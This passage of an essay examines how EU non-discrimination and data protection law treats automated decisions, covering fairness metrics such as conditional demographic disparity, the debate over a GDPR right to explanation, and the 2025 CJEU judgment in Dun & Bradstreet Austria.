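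Amazon has since closed Clarify to new customers. AWS's *Clarify availability change* gives the date as 30 July 2026, although AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity in Predicted Labels (CDDPL)* says 30 June. Existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon plans no new features. It advises everyone else to calculate the bias metrics, which it describes as "standardized arithmetic", with free Python software and to consult its documentation for the exact formulas. The formula given there for CDD is the faulty one.

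The Oxford researchers and their colleagues presented their own toolkit in *OxonFair* (2024). Several toolkits already existed, including FairTest, Aequitas and Themis-ml, which the paper cites.

### "The law is not a decision tree"

Developers often want to know what score their system needs to be legal. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, reply that it usually depends. As they put it in their subtitle, the law is not a decision tree (a fixed sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in a verdict).

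*Seymour-Smith*, the source of the "gold standard", illustrates their point. The Court settled how to make the comparison but not how large a difference matters. British employees needed two years in a job before they could claim compensation for unfair dismissal, and 77.4% of men but only 68.9% of women met the requirement. The Court thought these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women met it. With equal numbers of men and women, those rates would give a demographic disparity of about 0.11, not far below Berkeley's 0.14.

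The same number can also mean different things in law. In *YS v NK*, a man challenged cuts to a type of large pension common in the 1990s. The cuts affected more men than women. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought any such effect would merely reflect that men earned more and held more of the senior jobs. CDD would show only that the cuts fell mostly on men. Weerts and colleagues conclude that the law is concerned with rules that reinforce existing inequality, and that developers should ask whether their own rules do this instead of aiming for a threshold.

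A score also cannot distinguish direct discrimination from indirect, which matters because a company can rarely justify direct discrimination. Amazon once developed a recruitment program that marked down CVs mentioning a women's chess team or an all-women's college, though it says it never used the program. According to Weerts and colleagues, whether a European court would classify this as direct discrimination depends on whether attending such a college is "inextricably linked" with being a woman. The Court has not applied that test consistently.

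A claimant may not need the statistic. A Dutch student complained that face-recognition software for online exams often failed to recognise her, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepted her experience, together with published research on such software, as prima facie evidence of discrimination, so the university had to prove that it had not broken the law. Intuition may therefore be more useful against algorithms than Wachter and colleagues suggest, at least when the person can see the system fail, which a job applicant cannot do if a program silently discards their CV.

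Much of this agrees with the 2020 paper, which also leaves thresholds to judges. The remaining disagreement is over how much a standard metric helps. Wachter and colleagues think it would give claimants a starting point and stop companies from picking whichever metric makes them look best. That argument is strong for hidden, large-scale decisions, provided nobody treats a low score as proof that there was no discrimination.

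### A test on three datasets

*Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) examines how CDD changes when a model is trained to satisfy ordinary demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable results for each group. The researchers used three American datasets: COMPAS, which records whether 7,214 criminal defendants were arrested again; Adult, which contains census income data on 48,842 people; and admissions data for 124,557 law-school applicants. They expressed both measures as ratios from 0 (complete inequality) to 1 (perfect equality), so their scores are not comparable with Amazon's.

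The table gives their results for race, before and after they made the model meet a minimum level of demographic parity.

| Dataset | Subgroups formed by | Demographic parity, before and after | CDD, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Earlier convictions | 0.72, 0.82 | 0.71, 0.57 |
| Adult | Education | 0.39, 0.73 | 0.07, 0.49 |
| Law school | Grade-point average | 0.51, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.71 |

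Both measures improved on two datasets, but on COMPAS, treating black and white defendants more equally overall made the results less equal among people with similar records. A developer who reported only demographic parity would have reported an improvement. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues suggest that such a correction may go too far and disadvantage the other group, but that society might sometimes want this to compensate for past inequality.

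Achieving the Adult result reduced accuracy. The constrained models were right only 60% to 70% of the time. A program that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time, because that is the share of people in the data who have low incomes.

The experiment shows that the choice of measure matters in practice. It is weaker evidence about compatibility with EU law, since the data are American and no court has ruled on any of the models. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues also propose that legislation set a permitted margin of disparity and that developers who stay within it be presumed innocent. This would give companies certainty but would weaken the case-by-case judgment that the Oxford paper set out to protect.

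### Who chooses the subgroups?

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their conditioning variables arbitrarily, because they had no legal or other experts to consult. The choice of variables can determine whether a disparity appears. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, the case in which the Court of Justice introduced the idea of indirect discrimination, a German company excluded part-time workers, most of whom were women, from its pension scheme. Anyone who compared part-timers only with part-timers, and full-timers only with full-timers, would find that the company treated both sexes alike, because they would be using the exclusion of part-timers to justify the disparity it caused.

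Less obvious variables raise the same difficulty. Comparing university applicants by their grades can be unfair if discrimination at school has lowered some pupils' grades. In the two-department example, conditioning on department makes the university appear fair, but it doesn't explain why the department that attracts women has so few places for its applicants.

Wachter and colleagues want courts to decide which factors are reasonable, but in Clarify the customer decides, usually long before any court is involved. Amazon also leaves the customer to judge how large an imbalance is significant. This discretion is sensible for an internal check. A careful company could try several variables and keep all the results, but one that expects a lawsuit has an incentive to keep only the most favourable result.

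A claimant would struggle to calculate a rival figure. Wachter and colleagues concede in a footnote that, unless regulators step in, companies will probably be the only ones with the data and expertise to calculate these statistics. During the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud, parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. Even a cooperative company may not know its applicants' ethnicity or religion, which it would need to calculate CDD. Wachter and colleagues accept that they are in effect asking organisations to collect more of this information.

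## The right to explanation in parliaments, guidance and the EU court

In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR does not oblige companies to explain automated decisions to the people affected. Politicians and regulators took up parts of their argument, but in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does require such explanations.

### The argument of 2017

Wachter and colleagues began by distinguishing two possible meanings of "explanation". A lender, for example, can explain how its scoring system works in general, including the types of data it uses and how a low score affects the interest rate. It can also explain one applicant's score, including the data it considered about that person and how heavily each item counted. The lender can give the general explanation before or after a decision, but it can normally give the individual one only afterwards, unless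 the model is so simple that anyone who knows it can predict its results.

They then searched the GDPR for a right to have an individual decision explained. That right is missing from the safeguards in Article 22(3) and appears only in recital 71. The Court of Justice had held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital may help interpret a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule".

In 2013 the European Parliament proposed a binding right to an explanation. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted it in a recital, and the final text put it there. Wachter and colleagues concluded from this drafting history that legislators had left the right out of Article 22 on purpose.

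Articles 13 and 14 require a company to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" around the time it obtains someone's data, when there is usually no decision to explain yet.

Article 15 was harder to dismiss because it lets people request the same information at any time, including after a refusal. Wachter and colleagues argued that identical words should have the same meaning in all three articles, and that the shared phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to the future. They also pointed to the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which contained a similar right that national courts had mostly read narrowly. In 2014, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let the credit agency SCHUFA keep its scoring formula secret. An Austrian decision allowed more disclosure, including the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secrets. The researchers called it "plausible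 (but unlikely)" that a court would one day find a right to explanation in Article 15.

*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* argues that the right should exist, though its title doesn't suggest this. Its first recommendation is to add the right to Article 22(3) of the GDPR, because the right to contest a decision may be meaningless to someone who can't understand the decision.

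### Functional readings

Selbst and Powles thought the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" plainly describes an explanation, whatever one calls it. They argued that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who probably has no technical training. They proposed a functional test, under which the information must at least let people use their other rights. Someone who suspects discrimination, for instance, should learn enough to judge whether they have a claim.

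They also disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Most trained models always give the same output for the same input, so a complete account of the model and a person's data explains that person's result. In the earlier loan example, an applicant who knows the lender's formula and her own finances can work out why her application failed.

This argument is strongest when a company discloses everything, which neither side thought the GDPR required. If the lender disclosed only that it looks at income and debt, the applicant could check those figures for errors but couldn't reconstruct the refusal. Selbst and Powles doubted that such a list would explain much. They left the required amount of detail flexible, partly to avoid ruling out complex models that a company can usefully explain in another way.

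Malgieri and Comandé emphasised understanding in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*. They observed that people often do not know about the algorithms used to judge them and could not understand them if they did, and that even a company using a machine-learning model may not understand it. They called what was missing "legibility", which disclosure alone does not provide.

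The two sides were partly answering different questions. Wachter and colleagues asked what legislators had written and removed, while their critics asked what a person would need in order to use the rights that remained. SCL's *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2018), an article for technology lawyers, sided with the critics but argued that everyone was neglecting a company's wider duty to account for what it does with data.

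Selbst and Powles also warned that the first company sued under these provisions would cite the 2017 paper's title in its defence, even though the paper accepts a right to some explanation of how a system works.

### An explanation may not be a remedy

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, raised an objection that applies whichever side is right about the text. Privacy law has a history of giving individuals rights that take too much work for an ordinary person to use. Edwards and Veale thought useful information about an algorithm's logic was easier to produce than most people assumed, but they feared this would encourage a "transparency fallacy", in which people mistake information for a remedy.

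A rejected borrower who receives a clear explanation still has to spot any mistake, complain and perhaps go to court. She also sees only her own case, so she may not notice that the lender treats a whole group badly. Wachter and colleagues shared some of this concern and recommended that a trusted third party be able to examine automated systems, including when the explanation would be too complex for the person concerned.

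### Evidence to Parliament

In early 2017 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into algorithms in decision-making. Wachter and colleagues wrote that their informal talks with the charity Sense about Science had partly inspired it. Wachter submitted written evidence, and the committee questioned her in person on 14 November. According to the University of Oxford, the committee's May 2018 report has a section on the right to explanation that cites her evidence. This counts as a citation under the grades set out earlier.

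The House of Lords was meanwhile considering the Data Protection Bill, which was to supplement the GDPR in British law. Oxford links four of the proposed amendments to Wachter's research. Amendment 74 concerned automated processing, 119 concerned explanation, and 134 concerned automated decision-making. Amendment 183 would have added a "right to information about individual decisions by public bodies based on algorithmic profiling". The amendments' supporters later dropped all four.

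Oxford dates the list of amendments to a week before Wachter appeared before the Lords committee on artificial intelligence, but it may have copied the date on which the House fixed the order of debate, which such lists also carry. The list could therefore be later than her testimony. Either way, the main recommendation of the 2017 paper matches the subject of amendment 119.

### Token humans and the regulators' guidelines

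The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based "solely" on automated processing. Wachter and colleagues warned that a company might avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU regulators' Article 29 Working Party rejected this workaround in its guidelines of February 2018, which require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

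The University of Oxford claims that Wachter's work led to this change. As evidence, it reports that the Working Party took account of her research and included the papers on the right to explanation and on counterfactuals in its recommended reading, on page 37.

Crediting the 2017 paper with the regulators' "token gesture" sentence is too generous, although the timing fits. Selbst and Powles quote the sentence from the draft of October 2017, some nine months after the paper went online. But the idea was much older. In 2001 the legal scholar Lee Bygrave had argued that a decision still counts as automated if a person formally makes it without actively assessing the computer's result, and the 2017 paper cites him for this point. A reading list shows that the regulators knew Wachter's work, but not that they took this sentence from it.

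Oxford also says that the Working Party's guidelines cite counterfactuals as good examples of explainable AI, and that the paper on them "heavily influenced" *Explaining decisions made with AI*, 2020 guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Oxford gives page numbers for the first claim but only links to the whole ICO guidance for the second, so the stronger claim is harder to check. The ICO wrote the guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, where Wachter and Mittelstadt had both worked, so their ideas could easily reach the people writing it. Parliament has since rewritten Britain's rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

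### A phone contract in Vienna

The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A woman the judges call CK had sought a mobile phone contract at €10 a month. The operator turned her down because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had given her only a score and a statement that certain social and demographic data had "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the agency had complied,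 although it had told CK nothing more.

CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that get the same value. The expert also wanted her to see other people's scores, so that she could check whether the agency had told the truth. CK had reason to doubt this, because the information she had received suggested that her credit was very good.

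In 2022 the Vienna judges referred the case to the CJEU, which paused it until it had decided another case about the credit agency SCHUFA. The German court's 2014 ruling on SCHUFA had been one of the 2017 paper's main examples of the "solely" problem, because the judges found no automated decision where the agency supplied a score and a human then decided. In December 2023 the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

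The Court also treated Article 22 as a general ban on such decisions, which applies even if no one objects. Wachter and colleagues had recommended a wider reading of "solely" and a clear ban. The law moved in that direction, though this alone doesn't show that they caused the change.

### What the Advocate General cited

Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) advised the court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* before the judges ruled. One of his footnotes lists nine academic works on "meaningful information" and praises the diversity of their positions. The list includes the 2017 paper, the Goodman and Flaxman article it was written to refute, and a paper by Edwards and Veale.

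He relied on the other side of the debate for his reasoning. He cited Selbst and Powles when he concluded that "meaningful information" must be "understood functionally", and again when he decided that a company need not disclose details too technical for a layperson. He cited Malgieri and Comandé on the word "meaningful", which some language versions of the GDPR render as understandable and others as significant. He thought the information should be both.

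His central conclusion was that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making works and of its result. The footnote to that sentence cites T. S. Cabral, a later writer who found three legal bases for the right in the GDPR. It does not cite Wachter or Selbst and Powles.

### The judgment

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU adopted the Advocate General's phrase. Starting from the right to contest a decision, the court reasoned that people cannot contest a decision properly if they don't understand the reasons for it, so the right to information in Article 15 has to give them that understanding. The judges read recital 71 as support.

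Wachter and colleagues were wrong about the result, but they had considered an argument close to this one. They had written that judges might infer a right to explanation from the right to contest, and they accepted that recitals can resolve ambiguity. They saw no ambiguity in Article 22(3). The Court did not need to find any there, because it used the recital to interpret Article 15, which the researchers had conceded was unclear.

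The formal ruling requires an explanation of the "procedure and principles" "actually applied" to the person's own data to reach a specific result, so a general leaflet about credit scoring would not be enough. A defender of the 2017 paper could point out that "procedure and principles", on its own, sounds like a description of the system.

The formula that the Vienna expert had asked for would not suffice either, because the judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. They cited the Working Party's guidelines, which tell companies to find simple ways to convey the reasons or criteria behind a decision. The company must also make clear which personal data it used, and it cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse.

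The Court ruled that a company wanting to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets generally defeat a request for access is therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Review by a regulator or court resembles the trusted third party that Wachter and colleagues had wanted, but it covers individual disputed requests and is not a system of audits.

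The defence in the judgment is trade secrecy, not the claim that no right to explanation exists, so the judgment does not confirm Selbst and Powles's prediction.

### Did the Court endorse counterfactuals?

In paragraph 62 the judges wrote that in a case like CK's, the national court could find it legally sufficient, for example, to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed much the same thing in their paper on counterfactuals.

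The match isn't exact, because the Court didn't ask for the smallest change. Our lender might comply by telling the applicant that each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.01 to her score, as long as she also knows the score she needs.

A single counterfactual could also fail to meet the judgment's other requirements. The Court wants people to understand which of their data the company used, but an applicant who hears only that an income of £50,000 would have been enough doesn't learn that the lender also looked at her debt. The agency in CK's case must also explain any difference between its actual assessment and the favourable one it showed her, and a list of hypothetical changes wouldn't do that.

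According to the expert, the data the agency had processed included her date of birth, address and sex. This points to another limit, because learning that a different age or sex would have got her the contract would be no use to her as advice. She might still use it to challenge the decision, as with the law students whose predicted grades depended on race.

There is no direct evidence that the judges took the idea from Oxford. The judgment cites no academic work, so the absence of Wachter's name means little. The Advocate General's Opinion recommends describing the method, the criteria and their weighting, perhaps with anonymised examples of similar cases. It doesn't mention the counterfactual paper or suggest varying the data. The idea could have reached the Court indirectly, since the Court relied on the Working Party's guidelines, which Oxford says cite the paper. But the passages the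 Court quotes are about simplicity and tangible examples, not counterfactuals.

The judges left the Vienna court to decide exactly what CK should receive. By then, more than five years had passed since an Austrian court first ruled in her favour in a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year. She had won a right for everyone in the EU, but her experience also supports Edwards and Veale's point that individual rights take a lot of effort to exercise.

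### Article 86 of the AI Act

Douglas (2025) explains in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* that automated systems may replace human decision-makers or only support them. Even after the SCHUFA ruling, the GDPR's right to explanation does not cover a decision in which an official or employee actually weighs the computer's advice.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses that gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for recruitment and assessing creditworthiness. The decision need not be solely automated, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements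 of the decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act contains the wording on a right to explanation that legislators had kept out of the GDPR's binding text. Wachter and colleagues had asked for that wording to be placed in an article. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one, so since the 2025 judgment it matters most for decisions in which a human plays a real part. Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026.
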